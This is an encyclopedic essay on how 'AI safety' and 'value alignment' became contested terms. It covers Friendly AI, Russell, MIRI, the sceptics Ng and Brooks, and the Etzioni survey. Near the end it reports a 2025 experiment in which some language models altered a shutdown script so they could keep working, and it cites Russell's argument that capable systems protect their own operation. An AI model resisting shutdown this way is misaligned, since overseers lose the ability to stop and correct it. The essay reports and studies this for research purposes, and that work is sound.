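# Why "safety" and "value alignment" became disputed terms in machine learning, and what presenting safety as robustness and reliability changed

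## Where the words came from and what they mean

AI safety is research and practice aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Value alignment means making an AI system's objectives match human values. Both expressions spread in the mid-2010s, largely through people who worried about superintelligence (a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task) and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). Many researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, did not take this worry seriously. From about 2014, some of the people who were worried presented the same or an overlapping concern in terms the field already respected, such as how well a system copes with unfamiliar conditions. People have disagreed ever since about which harms "safety" covers,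 whose values "value alignment" refers to, and whether the original concern survived this reframing.

The use of "safety" and "alignment" has changed quickly enough to confuse people in the field. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, David Krueger, a machine learning researcher and a founding research director of the UK government's AI Security Institute, recalls a researcher telling him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. Krueger's 2021 PhD thesis described "AI safety" as the usual name, until recently, for technical work on existential risk, and "AI alignment" as a newer name more specific to that risk. Knowing who chose each word, and what they disliked about the alternatives, helps explain how "alignment" became the more respectable term.

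### From "friendly AI" to "value alignment"

The worry is older than the terms now used for it. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that if people set a machine to work and cannot effectively interfere with it afterwards, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really desire. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, later put the passage on his lecture slides next to King Midas.

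The first of the modern names was "friendly AI". In September 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist at the Singularity Institute, the non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out to write a short companion to a longer paper on building an AI. The following April, he told a mailing list in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001) that the companion was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), launched that June, applies the term to AI systems that are advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. This definition concerns outward behaviour and does not call for engineers to copy the human instinct for friendship into a machine. Yudkowsky also required that a solution not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs,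 and that designers assume nobody can restrain it by force.

Yudkowsky offered this work to "the academic and futurist communities" rather than to ordinary machine learning researchers. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction for general readers, contrasts the idea with the hostile machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*. The term still spread, and a January 2013 copy of Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* credits Yudkowsky with coining it and quotes a description of the idea from the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. Russell therefore knew this body of work well before he proposed a name of his own.

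"Safety" came into use more gradually. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011), a draft chapter for a Cambridge handbook, discussed ensuring that AI "operates safely" as it approaches human intelligence. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014, and *Superintelligence 21*, a session of an online reading group on the book, already refers to "the field of AI safety". The field was tiny, and the session points to a single paper as the field's main work on value learning, the idea that a system should learn what to value instead of receiving a fixed list.

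Krueger dates the deliberate adoption of "AI safety" to around 2015. He thinks people who cared about existential risk wanted to legitimise their subject by widening it to include problems like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. He belonged to the community he describes, so he is a good witness to how the change looked from inside. But this is his own reading, given years later, and it doesn't establish what each person who used the phrase intended. The uses just described also suggest that the words were in circulation before any campaign to broaden their meaning.

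Bostrom's book also popularized "the control problem", the question of how the makers of a superintelligence could keep it from acting against them. The researcher Paul Christiano, who later did much to shape the vocabulary, still preferred "AI control" in 2016. He used it to mean the problem of ensuring that AI systems do not competently pursue the wrong thing.

"Value alignment" entered this discussion in print on 14 November 2014, in a comment for the website Edge.org, *Of myths and moonshine*. In it, Russell (2014) argued that the danger came from machines' competence and had nothing to do with their waking up and turning evil. Engineers give a system an objective that matches human values imperfectly, and a capable system pursues it anyway. Such a system will also tend to protect its own existence and gather resources, because both help with almost any task. The Future of Humanity Institute,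 Bostrom's research group at Oxford, reprinted the passage in which Russell compares the result to the genie in the lamp: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

Russell's proposal mattered as much for the later history as the phrase did. He wanted AI researchers to change their field's goal from intelligence as such to intelligence provably aligned with human values, and he compared this with fusion research, where containment is part of the work. He added that the problem arises even for fairly unintelligent machines that work around people. He made the same point in a set of slides, which also listed the obvious difficulties (humans are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and values differ between individuals and cultures). A researcher who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could still accept the point about simpler machines, such as household robots, and start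 work on it.

### Who coined "alignment", and why MIRI chose it

The evidence on who coined the term conflicts. Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls that Russell suggested "alignment" to the institute in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. MIRI's records fit that reasonably well. Drafts of its research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October of that year and had "aligned AI" by 20 November, although earlier drafts already contained phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers". In MIRI's transcript of *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), Yudkowsky also says that he is following Russell in calling his subject "AI alignment". But the co-host of an event where Russell spoke asked him directly, and reported that Russell denied having coined the name of the problem.

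An older possible source of the term "value alignment" is Shapiro and Schachter's *User-agent value alignment* (2002). They studied what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) whose values differ, and must find incentives that make the agent serve the principal's aims. In their case, the principal is a user and the agent is a technological artefact with a limited range of perceptions and actions, so the two do not represent the problem in the same terms. They identified conditions necessary for trust between such parties and proved constructively that these conditions can always be created. The paper probably came from a mainstream venue, the spring symposium on "Safe Learning Agents" held by the AAAI, the main American scientific society for AI. The symposium is listed seventh in the society's programme (AAAI,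 2002), and the paper's report number ends in 07. Two years later, another of the society's spring symposia included a proposal for aligning an agent's objective function with human utility.

These pieces of evidence can be reconciled. Russell could have suggested to MIRI a phrase he had met elsewhere, or one he never thought of as a coinage, and his denial is known only secondhand. No one has shown that he had read the 2002 paper, which had 18 citations by one later count. Shapiro and Schachter were the first known to use "value alignment" in print for this kind of problem, but the term spread from Russell's essay through MIRI.

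MIRI dropped the word "value" for two reasons, according to Bensinger. People might have mistaken value learning, one part of the problem, for the whole of it. "Value alignment" can also suggest that humans and machines both have values that need to be brought into line, whereas "goals" or "preferences" sound more neutral when applied to a machine. In an explanatory page from around 2015, Yudkowsky objected to the rival names. He thought "control problem" sounded adversarial, as if a rocket already pointed in a bad direction and its builders had to wrestle with it, and "AI safety" made the work sound like an extra. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for bridges that stay up, he argued, and pointing an advanced system in the right direction should likewise be part of building it. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, an essay by another writer who prefers "alignment",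 adds that listeners take "safety" to mean that a harmless but useless artificial general intelligence would count as success.

Yudkowsky's objection to "safety" resembles Russell's point about fusion. Both wanted the problem treated as part of AI research and chose their terms accordingly, but they differed over how much the term should cover. Yudkowsky's page defined AI alignment as the whole topic of developing advanced machine intelligence so that running it produces good outcomes in the real world. Christiano later objected that this definition excludes nothing, because almost everyone in AI thinks their work does that. He used "alignment" for a narrower aim, now usually called intent alignment, which is that a system tries to do what its operator wants, even if it makes mistakes. Neither meaning had won when "AI alignment" took hold in 2018. Rohin Shah began a newsletter under that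 name in April of that year, and the Alignment Forum opened in July. By the time the researcher in Krueger's story spoke, chatbot makers had begun using "alignment" for the everyday work of getting language models to follow instructions.

"Value alignment" is also ambiguous. Russell wrote of the values of the human race, but the political science blog Duck of Minerva found that people in AI, when pressed, usually meant the values of the user. A Stanford course still teaches the term without settling its meaning. In that course, *Value Alignment* (Hu, 2026) defines it as designing AI agents that do what we really want, which could mean what we intend, what we prefer or what would be in our interest. It then adds a reading on which the agent must do what is morally right.

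### Robustness, reliability and alignment in a cleaning robot

The technical terms used to present safety as robustness and reliability are easier to distinguish with an example. The example here is a robot that cleans office floors at night and has learned from photographs of offices to tell rubbish from belongings.

Reliability means performing a specified function consistently, under stated conditions, for a stated time. If the maker of a cleaning robot specifies carpeted floors, working lights and one year of service, the robot is reliable to the extent that it cleans properly night after night in those conditions. Robustness means continuing to perform acceptably when inputs or conditions are unusual, changed or hostile. A robust robot still does a decent job when the lights fail, somebody leaves a wet umbrella in the corridor, or an employee tries to trick it. A robot could be perfectly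 reliable under its specification but not robust, if it stopped cleaning properly when the lights went out.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Suppose the owner moves the robot to a hospital, with shiny tiles, trailing tubes and people asleep. The distribution of scenes in the hospital, *Q*, differs from the distribution in the office photographs, *P*, so an error rate measured on *P* may be a poor estimate of the error rate on *Q*.

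An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. If *f*(*x*) is the label that the robot's vision system gives to an image *x*, the attacker looks for an image *x*′ that differs from *x* by at most a small amount ε, where *f*(*x*) is right but *f*(*x*′) is wrong. For example, a few barely noticeable specks on a vase change its label from "vase" to "rubbish". Szegedy and colleagues reported this weakness of neural networks in 2013. *AI Safety and AI Alignment* (Krueger, 2023) uses a figure from their paper to show students how deep learning falls short of its promise.

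An uncertainty estimate is a system's estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. It is calibrated if it matches the actual error rate. Suppose that over a month the robot labels 1,000 objects "rubbish" and gives each label a 10 per cent chance of error. If the robot is calibrated, about 100 of those labels are wrong. Its owner can then choose a chance of error above which the robot leaves the object alone and asks a caretaker. But calibration holds only on average and under particular conditions, so a robot that is calibrated in the office may be badly overconfident in the hospital.

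A robot can be robust and still have the wrong objective, as a small argument in Russell's essay shows. Suppose the state of the office depends on *n* variables and the robot's score depends on only *k* of them, with *k* < *n*. A system that optimises the score will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, the score might count the dust on the floor and the minutes taken (*k* = 2), while the people in the office also care about noise and the papers on their desks (*n* = 4). If full suction removes dust a little faster, the robot runs at full suction, however loud that is. If loose paper sheds dust, the robot throws the papers away. Russell says "often" rather than "always" because the argument needs some such link between the variables. If removing the papers doesn't improve the score, the robot has no reason to touch them. Once the link exists, robustness doesn't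 help, because a robust robot also throws the papers away in the dark, on tiles and despite pranks.

If the score is corrected to give papers, quiet and vases the weight that people give them, a robot with poor vision can still mistake a vase for a paper cup under a flickering lamp and crush it. Its objective is correct, and it would have steered around the vase if it had recognised it, so the robot is aligned but not robust. Krueger draws the same line in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, where he says that alignment concerns what an AI wants, not what it can do, so a system can fail its user simply because it doesn't know how to do the task.

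Researchers have built this separation into their schemes. In 2018, Ortega and colleagues published one from the AI company DeepMind, which Krueger's slides reproduce. It divides AI safety problems into specification (defining the purpose of the system), robustness (designing it to withstand perturbations) and assurance (monitoring and controlling what it does). The robot that bins the papers has a specification problem, and the one that crushes the vase has a robustness problem. Assurance includes finding out which of these problems a robot has. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats delegating to an agent as a decision under uncertainty. It models separately how well calibrated the agent's beliefs are, how closely its objectives match those of the person delegating, and what kinds of problems it can reach and solve. In that model, good calibration can't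 replace good objectives, though a person might sensibly accept some misalignment in return for enough capability.

This separation is less clear in the early definitions of alignment. MIRI's 2014 agenda called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", and in 2017 Christiano described AI alignment as building systems that "robustly advance human interests". Both definitions use an engineering word for dependability, with good reason, since a system that pursues the right goal only in the conditions its makers tested would do little to reassure anyone worried about superintelligence. The people who later presented the concern as robustness and reliability were emphasizing part of the original definitions, but they risked leaving out the part about which goals a system should pursue.

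### Boundary work and boundary objects

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn's idea of boundary work, which is how scientists mark off what counts as science from what does not, helps explain why people fought over these labels. The researcher who did "alignment" and not "crazy safety stuff" was doing boundary work. Such distinctions can determine whose papers reviewers take seriously and which students a professor will supervise. The people around MIRI understood this early. When Russell's essay came out, one reader in that circle remarked that a respectable, mainstream researcher was now saying something close to MIRI's view, and credited MIRI with having said it before it was respectable. Another suggested that MIRI present itself to companies as an institute for preserving an AI's goals when the AI modifies itself, without mentioning the fate of humanity. He thought the research would be much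 the same.

"AI safety" became a boundary object, a thing or word that several groups can work with together although each understands it differently. Yarin Gal, Krueger's fellow research director at the AI Security Institute, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher, and the two men could hold the same post without settling the difference. But listeners could no longer tell from the term what a speaker feared. According to Krueger, some of his colleagues therefore popularised "existential safety", a name for work aimed only at existential risk, to undo the dilution that had seemed strategically useful a few years before.

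## The view that talk of superintelligence is not serious science

While Russell and MIRI were choosing new names for the problem, many senior AI researchers objected to the subject itself. The strongest version of their argument was roughly that scientists need something to observe, and nobody had built a machine with general intelligence or knew how to. Accounts of how such a machine would behave therefore came from films, novels and philosophy. AI researchers had already hurt their field by promising too much, they argued, and frightening people with imaginary machines could hurt it again by leading to bad laws. Meanwhile, systems already in use had faults that researchers could study and fix.

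Some of these arguments are about whether the danger is real. Others are about the harm that discussing it could do, for example by leading to bad laws, and these would apply even if the danger were real. The sceptics usually made both kinds of argument together, so it is hard to tell how much of their confidence came from the evidence about machines.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the AAAI, set up a panel to consider where AI research might lead in the long run. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* names 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who became two of the best-known sceptics of the 2010s. The participants met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genetic material.

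Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on these questions suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and focusing on shorter-term challenges. Another subgroup listed several such challenges, including protecting privacy, getting machines to explain their reasoning, and preparing for criminals who might use AI. The co-chairs also thought the comparison with the biologists' 1975 meeting had limits. The biologists had met during a moratorium on fast-moving research, whereas AI researchers openly called their progress somewhat disappointing.

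The panel still wanted more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and the co-chairs expected technical work to improve understanding of how likely one was. So the subgroup was proposing to reassure the public before anyone had done that work. Its members relied on their experience of how slowly AI had moved, which was reasonable evidence in 2009 but could go out of date.

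In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman, who had co-chaired the panel, recalled that it had found the warnings too alarmist and had noted that they came from outside AI. Since then, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines had at last begun to see and hear. He gave no count, and he didn't mention better ways of describing the concern as a reason for the change.

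### No system to experiment on

Rodney Brooks, whose company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, gave a full version of this argument in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He thought worried people had mistaken progress in one part of intelligence for progress in all of it. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, could teach a machine to recognize a cat in a picture, but it didn't give the machine goals or an understanding of what a cat is. Brooks wrote that the Roomba perhaps had more intention than any other robot in the world, yet it didn't know that humans existed and treated a person like any other obstacle.

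Brooks thought a successfully malevolent machine would need to understand the world directly, manipulate objects better than people can, and know people well enough to outwit them. He expected this to take centuries. Engineers had been building winged aircraft for over 100 years before they got one to land on a branch as birds do. They succeeded by working out the mathematics, and faster computers alone would not have been enough.

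Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in an interview from early 2015, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but evil AI was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that". The Mars line makes a claim about method that is more interesting than the claim about dates people usually repeat it for. Ng thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and an engineer who doesn't know what those are can't test a safety measure for them.

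Ng kept using the comparison. *Andrew Ng Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, a version he gave under his own name on the question-and-answer site Quora, refers to "evil superintelligence" and adds that nobody has even landed on Mars yet. Fortune (2016) reported that he told a conference in March 2016 that he didn't object to others starting committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one. He had already served on the AAAI's committee.

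The people Brooks and Ng were criticising replied that this was not their argument. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) complained that some critics had probably not yet read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) argued, as Russell's essay did, that the harm would be a side effect of pursuing some other goal. On that account, Brooks's Roomba is less reassuring than he intended, because a much more capable machine would be dangerous if it couldn't tell people from furniture.

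Brooks could answer that such a machine would be too stupid to get its way. He assumed that a machine needs a deep understanding of people before it can beat them. Russell and MIRI could accept this and still worry, because a machine might understand what people want without having any reason to care about it. So the disagreement is partly about whether engineers can build a highly competent machine without also giving it the right goals, and nobody could test that in 2014.

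### Science fiction and AI winters

Brooks also noted that films had been telling the same story since *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a computer decides it can't trust humans and starts murdering them. The AAAI panel had likewise traced public fears to popular novels and films. The most official version of the argument was *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. Its panel of 17 experts, including Brooks and Etzioni, called the frightening portrayals of AI fictional, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

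An idea can come from fiction and still be true. But the sceptics had a point, because a vivid story makes an event easier to imagine and so makes it seem likelier than the evidence warrants. The danger in Russell's essay, however, comes from machines that do what their designers specified, so refuting the films' story about machines that rebel does not address it.

The Stanford panel's words "probably even possible" also went well beyond its task, which was to describe the effects of AI on a typical North American city by 2030. An expert can know a lot about self-driving cars in 2030 without knowing whether superhuman machines are possible. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* cites the same sentence and expresses surprise that AI researchers themselves were now calling such machines impossible.

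Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, used the field's history as evidence in *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), the talk that prompted Russell's essay on Edge.org. He described a cycle in which people promise that AI will soon do something, it doesn't, funding falls, startups crash and careers end. Researchers call these slumps AI winters. Lanier thought that people who looked forward to superintelligence and people who dreaded it shared one belief, which he compared to a religious belief in an entity that will soon hold supreme power. He objected to the mythology around the algorithms but not to the algorithms themselves, and had worked on face recognition.

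The comparison with AI winters works best against people who give dates. If a company promises a fully self-driving car by a certain year and fails, its investors have a reason to pull out. A warning without a date can't fail this way, but it can still add to a general impression that AI will soon be extremely powerful. That impression could attract investors who pull out when the results disappoint them.

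### Bad regulation and neglected harms

The Stanford panel argued that if society approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting policy missteps would slow development or drive it underground, and would impede work on making AI safe and reliable. It warned that scaremongering could feed opposition to useful technology. The panel also thought that trying to regulate "AI" in general was misguided, because AI isn't one thing and a medical device carries different risks from a drone.

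A reader who took "safety" to mean preventing car crashes and faulty diagnoses could still have read the panel as strongly in favour of it. The panel wanted governments to hire people who understood AI and to increase funding for research on its social effects. It also wanted to remove legal obstacles for outsiders who examine companies' systems for unfairness or security flaws.

Ng and Lanier thought that talk of superintelligence distracted people from existing problems. In 2017 Ng complained that people were using hype about evil AI to whitewash the more serious issue of job displacement (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). Lanier asked his audience to imagine cheap drones that kill people. He argued that it makes little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm sends them out, because the harm comes from the drones. In his view, talking about the algorithm lets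 everyone avoid the uncomfortable political question of how to stop such devices from spreading.

Lanier's example depends on the drone being the only way to do harm. If a system could also act through computer networks, money or people it had persuaded, a ban on drones would leave it other ways to do harm. Ng's complaint depends on the assumption that concern about one problem reduces concern about the other. This is plausible, because newspapers and legislatures have limited time, but neither he nor Lanier gave any measurement of it.

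An observation from the same period suggests that the two sets of problems overlapped. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, watched all four symposia on AI that the White House held in 2016. In *Transcript: Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), she recalled that researchers often insisted that talks cover only short-term issues, and that they definitely didn't want to think about superintelligence. When the same people described their own research, they raised control, transparency and bias, which Conn thought would matter for advanced systems too. She had her own reasons for wanting the two to overlap, but Seth Baum, a risk researcher who had attended one of the symposia, told her he had seen the same thing there and elsewhere.

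Dario Amodei, who had recently moved from Google to OpenAI, said he found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking. But he thought researchers studying how machine learning goes wrong should, for now, stick to the kind of systems people were building. He accepted much of Ng's point about productive work but did not think the long-term worry was silly.

### What "more than 25 years" means

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle part of the argument with a survey. He published the results in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016, and AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* summarises them. In March of that year, the AAAI sent an anonymous questionnaire on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, a title that honours long and significant careers in the field. The questionnaire quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question, "When do you think we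 will achieve Superintelligence?"

Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41 per cent. None expected superintelligence within the next 10 years, six (7.5 per cent) expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5 per cent) in more than 25 years, and 20 (25 per cent) never. Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon. On that reading, 92.5 per cent of these experts expected no superintelligence in the foreseeable future, and the public had no need to worry.

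Stuart Russell was one of the 54. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, objected in the same magazine that November, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Bostrom had asked highly cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who responded gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also observed that Etzioni could have run the headline that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. "Inevitable" is too strong for what the fellows were asked, but it's no more of a stretch than Etzioni's own conclusion.

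In Etzioni's survey, the reply "more than 25 years" covers both someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 and someone who expected it in 2900. Even exact dates wouldn't show whether waiting is safe, because that also depends on how long it takes to prepare. Waiting is safe only while the time until superintelligence arrives is comfortably longer than the time needed to prepare for it. The survey collected rough opinions about the first and none about the second. The World Economic Forum article argued that getting a good outcome would probably take several decades of research and coordination. If that's right, an arrival in 30 years leaves almost no time to spare. Dafoe and Russell illustrated the point with climate change, which few people would ignore merely because its worst effects are more than 25 years away.

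Ng's argument about method is the best answer to this. If nobody can do useful work until the design of the system is known, starting early doesn't help, however large *P* is. But in that case, it is not very reassuring that superintelligence is far off, because all the preparation would have to fit between the discovery of the right design and its use.

Russell had already addressed the argument that superintelligence is too distant to worry about in "Of Myths and Moonshine". On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed hopes of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, while crossing a road in London, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Addressing Brooks by name, Russell concluded that when an expert calls something impossible, the idea that proves him wrong may come within hours rather than centuries.

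The story shows that confident experts can be badly wrong about how far off a technology is, but not how often this happens. Russell wrote that none of it proves AI will end the world. Szilard also needed more than five years to get from his idea to a demonstration of uranium fission in March 1939, so the physicists had some warning. Brooks, however, undermined his own estimate of "centuries" when he cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found that experts had done no better than anyone else, and concluded that people were just guessing.

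In his published response, Etzioni partly agreed with Dafoe and Russell. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still thought that scientists should judge claims about risk by data, and that his survey had provided some.

### Why academics avoided the subject

Some researchers avoided discussing existential risk from AI for reasons largely unrelated to these arguments. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) knew of no technical research agenda that discussed the risk explicitly and at length, and suggested four historical reasons. First, existential safety involves so many present and future people that it is hard for a single researcher to pursue. Second, computer scientists had no tradition of writing about the harm their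 inventions might do. Third, most of the relevant work also applied to smaller, more concrete problems, so researchers tended to explain it in terms of those. Fourth, existential risk from AI first became popular as a science-fiction trope, and sensational press coverage reinforced that association, which deterred some academics.

Critch and Krueger wanted more research on the subject, and they didn't test these suggestions. Still, the suggestions matter for interpreting research from the previous decade. If a researcher writes only about robots that break vases, readers can't tell from her paper alone whether she thinks superintelligence is nonsense or thinks a paper about vases is easier to publish. Critch and Krueger regarded the overlap with ordinary problems as an advantage because it gave people with different worries something to work on together.

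### The view since 2025

Ng now objects to the word "safety" too. *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (Ng, 2025), which appeared in February during an international AI summit in Paris, proposed replacing "AI safety" with "responsible AI". Ng argued that AI, like a laptop, can be used well or badly but is neither safe nor unsafe in itself, and that the harm lies in applications such as fake pornography made without the subject's consent. He also claimed, without giving evidence, that the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park had slowed European AI by wasting time on science-fiction fears.

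Ng accepted that some products can be unsafe because of how they are built. An aeroplane, for example, can be unsafe even with a skilled and attentive pilot. His proposal therefore depends on whether AI is more like a laptop or an aeroplane, which may vary by system. The cleaning robot that throws away people's papers is closer to the aeroplane, since its owner is using it as intended.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed a more thorough alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the idea that AI is like a new species that will slip out of human control. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products, which depends on how quickly people and institutions change.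 They expect the whole process to take decades. They also doubt that a system would gain great power before anyone noticed it was pursuing the wrong goal, because it would first have to prove itself in less important jobs. Their argument doesn't require AI research to be slow, so surprises are less likely to undermine it than they were to undermine Brooks's.

Other sceptics still doubt the technology itself. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that large language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites him as putting the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at effectively zero, against 99 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A person can think that today's AI is overrated and also that companies are handling it recklessly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares many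 of LeCun's doubts about language models, but he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems.

The argument that there was nothing to experiment on has held up least well. In 2016 the Stanford panel described AI as a collection of specialised tools, each needing years of separate work, and expected no machines with lasting goals of their own in the near future. By 2026 one language model could translate, write software and answer questions in dozens of subjects, and companies were using such models as agents on long tasks. Selman's slides had listed as an open problem Etzioni's sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam", where a machine must work out that "it" is the table. Language models now handle such sentences routinely. These advances make it much harder to defend the estimate that superintelligence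 is "centuries" away, though they don't show that it is near.

Researchers can also test some of the behaviour that Brooks and Russell could only argue about. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down before they had finished. Some of the models altered the script and carried on. They may simply have been trying to complete the problems, without anything like malice. Russell argued in 2014 that a capable system would tend to protect its own operation in order to complete its task.

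An experiment on a language model in a staged setting is still not an experiment on a superintelligence, and Ng's question about whether safety measures will carry over to a very different system is still a good one. High test scores are also weak evidence against the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect methods to improve faster than the world adopts them. Tests of AI systems cannot settle whether alarm leads to bad laws or distracts from concern about jobs and unfair decisions, because both depend on what governments and the public do.

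## The view that safety should be presented as ordinary machine learning research

Ng had said he didn't know how to work productively on evil AI. Some researchers who took the long-term worry seriously thought that existing systems already had mild versions of faults that would matter more as systems became more capable, and that working on those faults was a practical way to start. On this view, a worry becomes research once someone can state it as a problem, test a proposed solution on an existing system, and publish the result at an ordinary conference.

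Researchers who disagree about what machines will be like in 50 years can still agree on whether a method solves a precisely stated problem. Experiments can expose bad ideas. Conference referees with no stake in the original worry review the paper, and an accepted paper helps a student get a job. None of this requires superintelligence to be near, or even possible. A method that keeps a cleaning robot from knocking over vases is useful even if Brooks was right about "centuries", and it may matter much more if he was wrong.

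Presenting safety as ordinary machine learning research favours problems that show up in existing systems. Researchers can't yet run experiments on a danger that would appear only in much more capable machines, so it may get little attention however serious it is.

### "Robust and beneficial"

From 2 to 5 January 2015, AI researchers, economists, lawyers and people worried about superintelligence met in San Juan, Puerto Rico. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organising committee included Russell, Horvitz, Selman, Peter Norvig of Google and the three founders of DeepMind. The institute, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge funded the meeting. The organisers kept journalists out and asked participants not to repeat what anyone had said without permission.

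The institute now calls the event an AI safety conference, but its title was "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Sessions covered jobs, law and how soon human-level AI might arrive. The original worry was also plain in the programme. On the Sunday, a three-hour session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" had talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk, with Yudkowsky on the panel. Its questions included whether "friendly AI" was possible.

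The open letter associated with the meeting, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is worded very differently. It recommends research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", which it explains as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Russell had made the same demand in his essay, illustrating it with a genie. The letter mentions "potential pitfalls" but never uses the words "superintelligence", "risk" or "safety", and it refers to the long-term debate only by mentioning the AAAI panel of 2008–09.

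More than 8,000 people signed the letter within about a year, and the institute's count later reached 11,251. Prominent signatories included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, as well as Stephen Hawking, Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The AAAI's magazine printed the text in December 2015 as a *Letter to the Editor* from the letter's first ten signatories, including the AAAI's president, Tom Dietterich.

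Etzioni also signed the letter, the year before he ran the survey he used to reassure the public about superintelligence. His positions were consistent, because the letter committed him to research on making AI do what people want, which a sceptic can also support. That made the letter easy to sign, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many researchers feared superintelligence.

Musk, who had spoken in the session on the intelligence explosion, gave 10 million dollars for a grant programme run by the Future of Life Institute. One of the grants supported Paul Christiano while he worked on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the best-known paper of this kind. The paper advised researchers not to dwell on scenarios such as an intelligence explosion.

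### Verification, validity, security and control

The letter came with a longer list of research topics, which the magazine published as an article by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was president of the Future of Life Institute. They began with short-term work on economics, law and ethics, and then divided the computer science into four areas. Russell and colleagues explained three of them with questions that an engineer might ask:

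- Verification: "Did I build the system right?"
- Validity: "Did I build the right system?"
- Security: how to stop unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- Control: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

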